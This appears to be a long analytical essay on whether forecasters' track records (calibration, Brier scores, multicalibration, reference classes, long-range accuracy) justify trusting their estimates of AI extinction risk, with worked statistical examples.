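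Forecasters can defeat this opponent by randomising, provided the opponent can't see the coin toss before acting. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the sequence of events and the forecaster picks a method. Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomise, but a forecaster who can will be able, in the long run, to bring their stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does. They need to know nothing about the weather except how their earlier forecasts turned out.

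Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) sketches a proof in which the forecaster may use only round numbers, such as multiples of 1%. If Nature had to announce its strategy in advance, including the odds of rain after every possible history, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, report the nearest round number, and be calibrated apart from the rounding. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, shows that the order of announcement makes no difference as long as both players can randomise. Since the forecaster can do well against any strategy they know, one randomised strategy must do well against all of them.

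This proves that a method exists but doesn't show what it looks like. Suppose a forecaster who uses multiples of 10% finds that it has rained on *more* than 30% of the days on which they said 30%, and on *fewer* than 40% of the days on which they said 40%. Tomorrow they toss a coin to choose between the two forecasts. Rain will help the record at 40% or hurt the record at 30%, depending on the coin. A dry day will hurt the record at 40% or help the record at 30%. The weather can't depend on the coin, so on average the help and the harm cancel, apart from a small amount due to the gap between 30% and 40%. If one of the two records is further off, the forecaster uses a biased coin that picks it less often. Unless some forecast already has an accurate record, there is always a suitable pair, because it can't rain too rarely on days with a 0% forecast or too often on days with a 100% forecast.

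The method reduces calibration error slowly. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that randomised strategies can in general do no better than reduce the error in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many forecasts.

The result means that a forecaster's calibration alone doesn't show that they know something about the events they forecast. The coin-tosser is calibrated, but says 30% rather than 40% for reasons that have nothing to do with tomorrow. Nobody thinks superforecasters toss coins, and a coin-tosser would do badly in a tournament. Höltgen notes that such backward-looking methods often end up just repeating the base rate.

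### Tests that an impostor can pass

Calibration may be too weak a test to identify real experts, but economists who have studied stricter tests have found mostly discouraging results. The main early theorem is Alvaro Sandroni's, from 2003, which Foster and Vohra describe in their survey. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a finite number of forecasts, and someone who knows the true probabilities will pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows only how the test works can also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable way. The proof uses the same kind of game as before. Roughly, a test that must not fail any theory that could be true can hardly fail anyone. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because an impostor can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

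Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give an example of a test that an impostor can pass without randomising. The test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The impostor says 100% whenever their average so far is too low, 0% whenever it is too high, and 50% when it is exactly right. Their average soon comes close to the frequency of rain, although most of the individual forecasts are absurd. Olszewski and Sandroni then prove that an impostor can pass any test that is unlikely to fail a true expert and that uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually issued.

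Researchers have found several ways round these results, each of which asks for something more than a list of forecasts and outcomes:

- The expert can hand over a complete theory at the start, including what they would forecast after events that never take place. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that an impostor can't reliably pass.
- The tester can assume something about the events. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, do this for events whose order makes no difference to their probability. A paper by Stewart instead gives the tester prior beliefs about the process and accepts a small chance of failing a true expert.
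- The tester can compare forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart's test, which Foster and Vohra describe, checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the occasions when a rival gave a particular forecast. A would fail it, because on the 100 occasions when B said 82%, A said 10% and 82 of the events happened.

Comparing forecasters works well when one of them knows the truth. According to the same survey, if none of them does, they can pass a comparative test with false forecasts, even without coordinating.

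These theorems are about impostors who know the test and can do any calculation. In one case that Foster and Vohra discuss, passing the test would require the impostor to factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The theorems are therefore no reason to suspect an actual superforecaster of cheating, but they do show that little can be inferred from a list of forecasts and outcomes without a further assumption about where the forecasts came from.

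### Calibration within subgroups

In the example with 1,000 forecasts of 1%, counting the 100 riskier events separately revealed the error. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) turned this kind of check into a general requirement called multicalibration. A model that predicts whether people will repay loans, for example, has to be calibrated for women, people under 30, people in rural areas, and women under 30 in rural areas, as well as for borrowers as a whole. The groups can overlap, but someone has to specify them in advance. The paper shows that for any collection of large groups, there is a model that is approximately calibrated on all of them and only slightly more complicated than the descriptions of the groups.

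We learn more about a single case from multicalibration than from ordinary calibration, because the forecast about one borrower comes from a model that is calibrated for every large group on the list to which she belongs. This still doesn't settle the forecast. Roth and colleagues point out that two multicalibrated models can disagree widely about many individuals. If the list included every possible group, down to groups of one, only the true individual probabilities would pass the test. But nobody could run that test, because each person supplies at most one outcome.

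A human forecaster's record can be divided into far fewer useful groups than a loan model's. The first season of the Good Judgment Project had 85 scored questions. Dividing them by region, subject and length would soon leave only a handful in each group, too few to show whether someone is calibrated. A group containing the extinction estimate is useful only if it also contains many scored questions.

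### Reconciling two forecasts

Roth and colleagues ask what two people should do if their models both fit the data but still disagree. They propose a procedure called Reconcile, which takes all the cases where the models differ by more than some tolerance and splits them by which model's forecast is higher. At least one of these two groups must be fairly large. The models predict different averages for that group, so at least one of them must be wrong. The procedure shifts that model's forecasts to match the observed average, then repeats.

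A and B, for example, disagree on every question. On the 100 questions where B is higher, B's average is 82% and A's is 10%. Since 82 of those events happened, A has to change to 82% on those questions, which lowers A's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.038. On the remaining 900 questions, A says 10%, B says 2%, and 18 of the events happened, so A has to change to 2%. A's score falls to 0.032, and the two now agree on every question.

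The procedure always ends this way. If the models differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of the cases, then a correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least

$$\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

Brier scores can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited, and the process stops only when the models agree on nearly every case. People who accept the same data therefore can't go on disagreeing about most individual probabilities. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) calls individual probabilities unknowable but falsifiable. It also describes a 2024 extension by Du and colleagues in which the models come to agree on both the forecast and the best action in each case.

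Roth and colleagues say that their process guarantees agreement, not truth. Both models can still be wrong when it stops, as they would be if A and B had both started with the same flat 10%. The authors also imagine a man named Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still differ, and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. Because few people are in his position, they argue, a decision-maker can send such cases to a panel of experts or give Kasey the benefit of the doubt.

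The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for AI extinction and the AI experts' 3% are in Kasey's position. The two groups could come to agree on every forecast they have had scored and still disagree about extinction, because there is no large set of extinctions to check either estimate against. The rarity of such cases is little comfort if extinction is the one people most want to get right.

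### The reply from proper scores

A defender of superforecasters can fairly object that most of these arguments concern calibration alone, and that superforecasters have a stronger credential. Tournaments rank people by Brier score, which rewards discrimination as well as calibration. A is perfectly calibrated but would finish far behind B. Someone who randomized forecasts as Foster and Vohra describe, or who balanced absurd forecasts to get a good average, would also lose. Roth and colleagues make a similar point about their example of a world with a 50% chance of rain every day. If its inhabitants met someone whose forecasts had a lower squared error on new data, they would have to admit that their own model was wrong.

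This reply is right as far as it goes, and it answers anyone who thinks that superforecasters have merely learned to match base rates.

But a Brier score is also an average, so one bad forecast hardly changes it. Suppose B gives 10% to a single event that deserved 80%. That adds $(0.1-0.8)^2 = 0.49$ to the expected penalty for the question, but only 0.0005 to the average over 1,000 questions. B's score rises from 0.0324 to 0.0329, and B still wins easily. The score is no better than calibration at identifying which of B's forecasts, if any, is bad.

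Being the best forecaster in a tournament also doesn't show that a forecaster is right. Foster and Vohra consider proper scores a good way to compare two forecasters, but not to validate one. Judging whether a score was as good as it could have been requires knowing how unpredictable the events were, which means already knowing something about their true probabilities.

### A forecast drawn at random

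A calibrated record does support one firm conclusion about a single forecast. Take all the occasions on which a calibrated forecaster said 1%, write each on a slip of paper, and draw a slip from a hat. The chance that the event on the slip happened is

$$P(\text{event on the slip happened}) = \frac{\text{number of events that happened}}{\text{number of slips}} = 1\%$$

This needs no assumption about the true probability of any event. It holds even for the set in which every forecast was wrong, because the probability comes from drawing the slip at random. It no longer holds once the reader learns something relevant about the slip. If the slip turns out to be one of the 100 riskier events, the reader should use 8.2% instead of 1%.

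The same reasoning can extend from past forecasts to new ones, if the scored forecasts are like a random sample from everything the forecaster will ever judge. Höltgen works out how often such a sample would mislead. Suppose the average gap between forecast and outcome in a large population of forecasts differs by $\varepsilon$ from the gap that someone finds in a sample of $d$ of them. The share of possible samples that miss by at least that much in a given direction is below

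$$e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

If a forecaster's probabilities are 20 percentage points too high on average over the whole population of forecasts, at most about a tenth of samples of 200 forecasts would show an error below 5 points. For samples of 500, the upper limit is 0.4%. A long record is therefore unlikely to make a bad forecaster look good, provided, as Höltgen says, that there is reason to think the sample is unbiased.

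For a single forecast ($d = 1$) with the same gap of 15 points, the formula gives a bound of 99%, which excludes almost nothing. Höltgen argues that a good record still always gives some reason, though perhaps a small one, to expect an event more strongly when the forecast is higher. That seems fair for a forecast that nobody had a particular reason to single out.

People single out AI extinction because the stakes are enormous, nothing like it has happened before, and the arguments for it are unlike those about elections or wars. The average height in a town is a sensible guess for a resident chosen at random, but a poor one for a resident chosen because she plays professional basketball. We would expect the basketball player to be taller than average, whereas the extinction estimate could be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the record. Defenders would have a stronger case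 if they had a class of scored forecasts that people had singled out for similar reasons, and the extinction estimate could be treated as a random draw from that class.

Even then the stakes would matter. Höltgen points out that calibration tells people how many events to expect but not which ones, and that this is enough only if they care about each event equally. If getting wet without an umbrella is three times as bad for someone as carrying one on a dry day, they should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. With calibrated forecasts, they can work out in advance how well they will do under this policy over a year. One wet walk is as bad as another, so it doesn't matter which forecasts were too low. But no mistake in a forecaster's record is as bad as a mistake about extinction would be, and accurate forecasts of a thousand elections wouldn't make up for it. When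 people face only a few grave decisions, such as how to treat breast cancer, Höltgen thinks they can't expect forecasts to be calibrated on so small a set, and suggests that it may be sensible to be more risk-averse than usual.

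## Which scored judgments resemble an AI extinction estimate

A forecaster's record is a reason to trust a new forecast only if the new forecast resembles the ones in the record. Any two forecasts are alike in some ways and different in others, so the reader has to decide which similarities matter. People who estimate the probabilities of events faced this problem long before anyone tried to rate forecasters.

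### The reference class problem for events

To estimate the probability that a customer called Alice will die within the next twelve months, a life insurer finds earlier customers who were like her and calculates what share of them died within a year. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, use this example to show why the method gives no unique answer. No earlier customer matches Alice in every way, so the insurer has to choose which differences to allow, and different choices lead to different death rates.

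Suppose that 0.5% of women Alice's age die within a year, that 4% of people with her heart condition do, and that her insurer has never had another customer in both groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's recommendation to use the narrowest class with reliable data doesn't help here, because neither group contains the other and the insurer has no data on the overlap.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects all the main theories of probability, though philosophers have often treated it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief can avoid it by allowing any set of beliefs that obeys the laws of probability, but then it is unclear why anyone should use those beliefs to make decisions. If they also require beliefs to fit the evidence, they have to say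 which facts about Alice count. Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as relative to a description. Alice's risk is 0.5% given her age and sex and 4% given her heart condition, without contradiction. He concedes that this doesn't settle which number the insurer should use.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem is much less serious for an insurer with thousands of customers, because it can use the outcomes to reconcile rival models, but they don't think statistics can solve it for a single case.

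When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that forecasters could still compare its exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

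### The same problem for judgments

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that anyone evaluating a forecaster also has a reference class problem. The evaluator uses other judgments to estimate how far off a given judgment is likely to be. An extinction estimate belongs to many classes of judgments, and a superforecaster's record differs from class to class.

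| Class of judgments | What a typical superforecaster's record contains |
|---|---|
| All of their forecasts | Dozens or hundreds of scored questions, mostly on politics over the next year or so |
| Forecasts about technology | Far fewer scored questions |
| Forecasts more than ten years ahead | Little or nothing |
| Forecasts made without feedback on similar ones | Very little, since tournament questions close all the time |
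| Forecasts that rest on a long chain of argument | Unknown, since tournaments don't usually sort questions this way |

A hypothetical forecaster, Dana, has said 20% on 100 scored questions, and 20 of the events happened, so she looks perfectly calibrated. Twenty of the questions were about technology, and seven of those events happened, which suggests that her 20% should have been 35%. Six of the questions stayed open for more than a year, and none of those events happened, which suggests that her 20% was too high. Someone could use Dana's record to leave her extinction estimate alone, raise it or lower it, depending on which of these groups of questions they chose.

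The narrower classes are also less informative. If Dana's 20% were exactly right for technology, chance alone would produce seven or more events out of 20 about 9% of the time, and none out of six about 26% of the time. More relevant classes are usually smaller, and the most relevant class contains only the extinction estimate.

Many arguments for AI extinction have several steps: people will build very capable systems, some of these will have harmful goals, and nobody will be able to stop them. If an argument has five steps and the forecaster gives each an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole argument has a 33% chance of holding. At 60% per step, the chance is 8%. An error of 20 percentage points is common and forgivable on one ordinary question, but the same error at every step changes the final estimate by a factor of about four. Readers would learn more from a record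 of multi-step forecasts than from a record of single questions, but nobody seems to have assembled one for superforecasters.

### The forecaster who announces an alien landing

To defend their view, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who has been very accurate about elections and who announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. They say this wouldn't change their minds about aliens at all, because the subject is too unlike elections for the forecaster's skill to carry over. They think the same is true of AI extinction.

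Most people would share their reaction to the announcement, and it refutes the idea that a good record makes someone credible on every subject. But other features of the example contribute to that reaction. The forecaster offers no evidence, whereas participants in the XPT spent months on their forecasts and wrote out their reasons. An alien landing also seems so unlikely already that even a large adjustment toward the forecaster's view would leave it unlikely. Many people would also wonder whether the forecaster's judgment had deteriorated since the last election.

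In a milder version without these features, the same forecaster spends three months reading about the search for extraterrestrial life, publishes a long rationale, and puts the chance of detecting a signal by 2100 at 2%. Many readers would give that number some weight, though less than they would give an election forecast. They would probably give it more weight than the estimate of a stranger who had done the same reading, because they would expect the forecaster to be better at noticing weak arguments. AI extinction seems closer to this version than to the original one. The original example therefore shows that skill can fail to carry over, but not how much of it carries over to AI.

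### The generality problem

Philosophers have argued about a very similar question since the 1970s. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If Smith looks out of the window and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby, the belief is justified because seeing usually leads to true beliefs.

Conee and Feldman (1998) point out a gap in this account. Smith's belief came from a particular sequence of events in his eyes and brain, which happened only once. Reliability is a tendency, so only something that lasts, such as an eye, or a type of process that can be repeated can have it. Smith's process belongs to many types, including forming beliefs by sight, identifying trees by their leaves, and forming beliefs on a Wednesday. Some of these types are much more reliable than others. Until reliabilists specify which type counts, we can't use their theory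 to determine whether Smith's belief is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

A forecaster's extinction estimate also comes from a process that happened once. The estimate can accurately be described as a careful forecast by someone with a good record, as a guess about an unprecedented technology, or as a number written down after reading a lot of speculative argument. A defender will naturally use the first description, and a critic the other two.

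Reliabilism also has to change before it can cover probabilities, because a 20% forecast isn't true or false the way a belief is. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn (2014) proposes measuring a process's reliability by its calibration, an idea he credits to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He finds that a process can be reliable even if the degrees of belief it produces aren't close to the truth. Someone who gives every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads is 50 percentage points from the truth each time, yet there is nothing wrong with how they judge coins.

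Tang addresses the same question in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, but starts from the grounds of a belief instead of the process behind it. On this account, roughly, a person is justified in being 20% confident if the evidence they are relying on makes the event 20% likely. *What is justified credence?* (2017) argues that the same degrees of belief are justified under both accounts, properly understood.

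These theories come close to stating the argument from a forecasting record as a general theory of justified probabilities. But like that argument, they depend on a reference class, and neither specifies which class an extinction estimate belongs to. Dunn's account needs a set of judgments over which to check calibration. Tang's needs a description of the grounds for a judgment, and the same grounds could be described very differently, as "the arguments about AI that this forecaster found persuasive" or as "a set of arguments about a new technology".

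A critic of track records who ignores the forecaster and assesses the arguments will still have Hájek's problem if they turn the arguments into a number, since they will have to decide which past cases the arguments resemble. Their approach does have some support in the philosophical literature. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem, and Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that Bishop's examples don't show this. If Conee is right, a theory that looks directly at a person's evidence may not need to classify the process by which they formed their belief.

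### Looking for a rule that picks the class

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable data would rule out judging an extinction estimate by everything the forecaster has ever said. It wouldn't settle whether to use the forecaster's judgments about technology or those about the distant future, because the two classes overlap and neither contains the other. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter rule, to use a class that nobody could divide further in a way that changes the frequency. Roth and Tolbert note that finite data can't confirm that a class meets this standard. Meeting it in Dana's case would require showing that her calibration doesn't depend on subject, horizon, style of reasoning or anything else.

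Another possible rule is to class together judgments that come from the same habit of thought. This is the most promising rule, because it explains why the class matters: if the same habit produced two judgments, its faults should show up in both. It also gives the written rationale a clear use. But habits, too, can be described broadly or narrowly. "Start from a base rate and adjust" describes nearly everything a superforecaster does, including the small and much less successful part that could be described as "choose a base rate when no obvious one exists".

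Applied to forecasting records, Hájek's solution for events would describe each record relative to a class of questions, such as "well calibrated on political questions that close within a year". That description is accurate, but the reader still has to decide whether those questions resemble the one about extinction.

So the choice of class is somewhat arbitrary under all of these rules, but some choices are still better than others. The insurer has more reason to classify Alice by whether she has a heart condition than by the first letter of her name, because there is plenty of evidence that heart conditions affect death rates and names don't. Researchers can gather similar evidence about judgments by checking whether people who are accurate on one kind of question stay accurate when the subject or time horizon changes.

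### Whether accuracy carries over to new subjects

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tried to teach calibration in two experiments published in 1980. In the first, people made 200 probability judgments in each of eleven sessions and got detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over partly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with only three sessions, had much the same result.

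The trainees' improvement did not carry over to some of the new tasks, even though these were all laboratory exercises and far more alike than election forecasts and extinction estimates. This slightly weakens the argument from a forecaster's record. But the trainees had only learned to correct their use of numbers. Superforecasters have also shown discrimination, meaning they tended to give higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, and this takes more than correcting how they use numbers.

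For his Expert Political Judgment project, reported in a 2005 book, Tetlock asked experts to forecast about seventeen political and economic outcomes in each of four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reproduces the scores. On short-term questions, one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average, both inside and outside their fields. On longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead, the gap was about 16 points inside and 14 points outside. On short-term questions in their own fields, the experts were slightly better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their forecasts there accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, against 14% elsewhere.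 This advantage disappeared on the longer questions.

This gives some support to defenders of extinction estimates, because the experts were almost as well calibrated outside their specialties as within them. But a typical gap of 15 points is large, so the project mainly shows that mediocre calibration carries over from one part of world politics to another. It is weaker evidence that someone with excellent calibration would keep it. The test was also narrow, because the questions were much the same for every country.

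How researchers choose their questions also affects calibration, even when the people and the subject stay the same. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting reported an experiment in which the same people answered two sets of questions and said how confident they were. On general-knowledge questions of the kind earlier psychologists had used, people were badly overconfident, averaging about 67% confidence but getting only 53% right. On questions about which of two German cities was larger, with the cities drawn at random from all the large ones in West Germany, they averaged about 71% confidence and got 72% right.

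The researchers explained this by the clues people use. Someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger may pick the one with a football team in the top division. People learn from experience roughly how often such a clue works, so their confidence is about right when the cities are chosen at random. But quiz writers prefer surprising questions, where the usual clues lead to the wrong answer. Peter Juslin's experiments, published in 1994, support this explanation. People were overconfident on questions that somebody had picked as good tests of knowledge, and much less so on questions picked at random from the same subject.

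Tournament organisers often pick questions because the answers are uncertain, so superforecasters have shown good calibration on fairly hard questions. But good calibration depends on having learned how well one's clues work. A forecaster who has followed a hundred elections has some idea how much a five-point lead in the polls is worth. Nobody has had the chance to learn how often arguments that a new technology will kill everyone turn out to be right, or whether the arguments that sound best are the ones that hold up. A forecaster can therefore be overconfident or underconfident about extinction while using the same habits that worked well elsewhere.

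### Forecasts beyond ten years

Extinction estimates usually run to 2100, so records on long-range questions would be especially useful. Muehlhauser looked for such records and found little he could learn from. Past forecasts were often too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and many had no clear incentive to be accurate. There was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

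Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of more than 400 old long-range forecasts, and Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from that too. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. It therefore marked a 1975 forecast about the antennas at deep-space stations in 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the antennas had been in place since 1972.

The superforecasters' own records cover periods too short to settle this, since most questions in the Good Judgment Project were about events one to six months away. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at putting more than 50% on the right answer. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer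 periods, though he doesn't claim to know. A forecast made in 2022 for 2100 covers a period about 75 times as long as 375 days.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

The best evidence on long horizons comes from a side project of Expert Political Judgment. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both sets of forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or other groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also predicted changes to national borders, including secessions, in 40 cases. Some participants specialised in one of these subjects, and the rest were well-educated generalists or specialists in something else.

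The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score someone would have earned by using the overall frequency of change as the probability for every case. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Question | Share that changed | Base rate only | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
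| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists and non-specialists both beat the base rate at 25 years, on nuclear status and on borders. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists had no advantage. They gave 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 14% to those that didn't, while the non-specialists gave 41% and 14%. Errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear status.

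These results also bear on whether performance on one subject carries over to another. Forecasters were well calibrated on both nuclear status and borders, although this is partly because 65% of all the answers were zero and most of the events didn't happen. The nuclear specialists' advantage was mainly in discrimination, and border specialists had no such advantage on their own subject. Averaged over the three periods, forecasters' probabilities were about two percentage points too high on nuclear status and two too low on borders, so a correction based on the nuclear forecasts would have made the border forecasts worse.

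Tetlock and colleagues say they chose questions that would give forecasters a chance of doing well. They wanted variables that change slowly, and accepted only those where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. A forecaster who predicts "no change" in such a variable will usually be right, and if it has changed several times before, there are past cases to learn from. A country that builds a nuclear bomb usually has a weapons programme years earlier, and the researchers suggest that a few simple questions might reproduce most of the experts' judgments: whether the country has an active programme, whether it feels threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could persuade it to stop. They add that the period was calm.

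AI extinction has almost none of these advantages. It has no past cases, and there is no list of similar countries with different known outcomes. AI systems are changing quickly, so the present is a poor guide to 2100. The study is still useful to defenders because it shows that accuracy doesn't have to vanish after five or ten years, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast AI over 75 years. The samples were also small, and the participants spent only about a minute on each country.

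The 1997 group also estimated how likely it was that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, which is a question more like one about extinction. The specialists on nuclear proliferation gave lower probabilities than the others for 10 years (5% against 13%) and 25 years (11% against 18%), and they scored better because no nuclear attack happened. Their lead depends on that single outcome, since they would have scored worse than the others if there had been a nuclear attack by 2007.

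For 100 years, the specialists estimated 40% and the non-specialists 42%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more accurate doesn't help narrow down the long-run risk. But the groups may have reached these similar estimates in different ways. If the risk stays constant, an 11% chance over 25 years implies about $1-0.89^4 = 37\%$ over 100 years, close to the specialists' 40%. An 18% chance implies about 55%, well above the non-specialists' 42%. This check is rough because it applies the formula to averages, but it suggests that the non-specialists didn't raise their estimates enough for the longer period.

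People's forecasts of nuclear war depended heavily on whether they thought nuclear deterrence was fragile. The correlation between seeing deterrence as robust and giving a lower risk of war rose from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.77 at 100 years. Views on deterrence had no correlation with forecasts of which countries would get the bomb. A good record on proliferation therefore didn't show whether someone was right about deterrence, the belief that mattered most to their forecast of nuclear war. The same could easily be true of AI if extinction estimates depend mainly on general views about intelligence or human institutions that ordinary forecasting questions don't test.

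### When transfer is more plausible

These studies give some guidance about when to expect a calibration record to carry over from one class of judgment to another, but they don't establish which class an extinction estimate belongs to.

Whether the forecaster is reasoning in the same way as in the scored forecasts matters a great deal, and this can vary within one estimate. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that very capable AI will exist by some date and a 5% chance that it will cause extinction if it does, which makes 3% overall. The 60% is a forecast about the pace of a technology, and a record on similar questions might show that it is probably within ten points of a careful answer. If the 5% is held fixed, that puts the overall estimate between 2.5% and 3.5%. But if the 5% could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5% to 30%, the overall estimate could range from 0.3% to 18%, even with the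 60% held fixed. The record supports the part of the estimate that was already less uncertain. Readers can tell which part that is only if forecasters publish the steps.

Base rates and feedback usually go together because both come from having many similar cases. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees made almost all of their improvement after one round of feedback, but that round covered 200 judgments. Forecasters can get some feedback on AI progress, and their record on AI questions is good evidence about that part of the problem, but they can't get feedback on whether advanced AI leads to extinction.

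A long horizon reduces accuracy less when the subject changes slowly. The nuclear specialists were more accurate over 25 years than either group was on borders over five. For AI, the long horizon and the speed of change compound the difficulty, because a forecaster has to guess what the technology will be like after decades of development and then what it will do.

The most persuasive record would cover several subjects with little in common. If a forecaster has been accurate on elections, epidemics, commodity prices and scientific discoveries, with no large bias on any of them, their skill probably doesn't depend on knowing one field, and a reader has some basis for assuming that the transfer error in a new field will be modest. Two subjects aren't enough, as the opposite biases on bombs and borders show. Even a record on ten subjects would be limited, because it would contain only questions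 that somebody had managed to word precisely and that had an answer within a few years. If forecasters make a particular kind of mistake on questions without those features, the record wouldn't show it.

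## What a record can show about small probabilities

Even if superforecasters' skill carried over perfectly to AI, where their median estimate of extinction risk is 0.38%, their records may not show whether they can tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% risk, or from one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who puts the risk of AI extinction at 1% with another who puts it at one in a million. If the first has the better record, they may only be slightly better calibrated on everyday events, and could still be overestimating very rare events by orders of magnitude.

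### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports the true probability of every event. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster by construction, but they find that we would have to score about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tail risks (the risks of rare events).

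The paper gives the calculation in a footnote. F and G differ on only 1% of the questions, and only slightly on those, so F's expected lead is tiny. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is the lowest probability G will give, the lead per question is on the order of $\varepsilon^2$ with the log score and $\varepsilon^3$ with the Brier score. Individual scores vary by chance far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. Over $N$ questions, chance therefore shifts the gap between the two average scores by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. Making this smaller than the lead takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ questions (a hundred million) with the log score and $1/\varepsilon^6$ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

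This calculation relies on the main text's assumption that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". F may get a set with many surprises while G gets an easy one. Nearly all of the hundred million forecasts are needed to average out this luck on questions where F and G would have given the same answers.

When forecasters in a tournament answer the same questions, the difference between their Brier scores shows who was closer to the truth, even though nobody knows the true probabilities. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains why. The unpredictability of the events adds the same amount to each forecaster's expected score, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

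### The same questions for both

The following calculation is this reference's own. It changes Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment only by having F and G answer the same questions.

Take the Brier score first. When the true probability $p$ is 1% or more, F and G give the same forecast and the difference between their scores is exactly zero. When $p$ is below $\varepsilon$, G's penalty minus F's is

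$$d = \begin{cases} \varepsilon^2 - p^2 & \text{if the event does not happen} \\ \varepsilon^2 - p^2 - 2(\varepsilon - p) & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

So F gains a little whenever nothing happens and loses much more when something does. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an average gain of $(\varepsilon-p)^2$. Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which they agree, F's lead is

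$$\mu = \int_0^{\varepsilon} (\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3} \approx 0.00000033$$

The variance of $d$ comes almost entirely from the rare events that happen:

$$\sigma^2 \approx \int_0^{\varepsilon} 4p(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon^4}{3}$$

This makes the standard deviation about 0.00006 per question, compared with about 0.3 when the questions were different. After $N$ questions, F's expected total lead is $N\mu$ and chance moves it by about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. If the total is roughly normally distributed, F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 times this amount:

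$$N = \frac{1.645^2\,\sigma^2}{\mu^2} \approx \frac{2.71 \times 3}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 81{,}000$$

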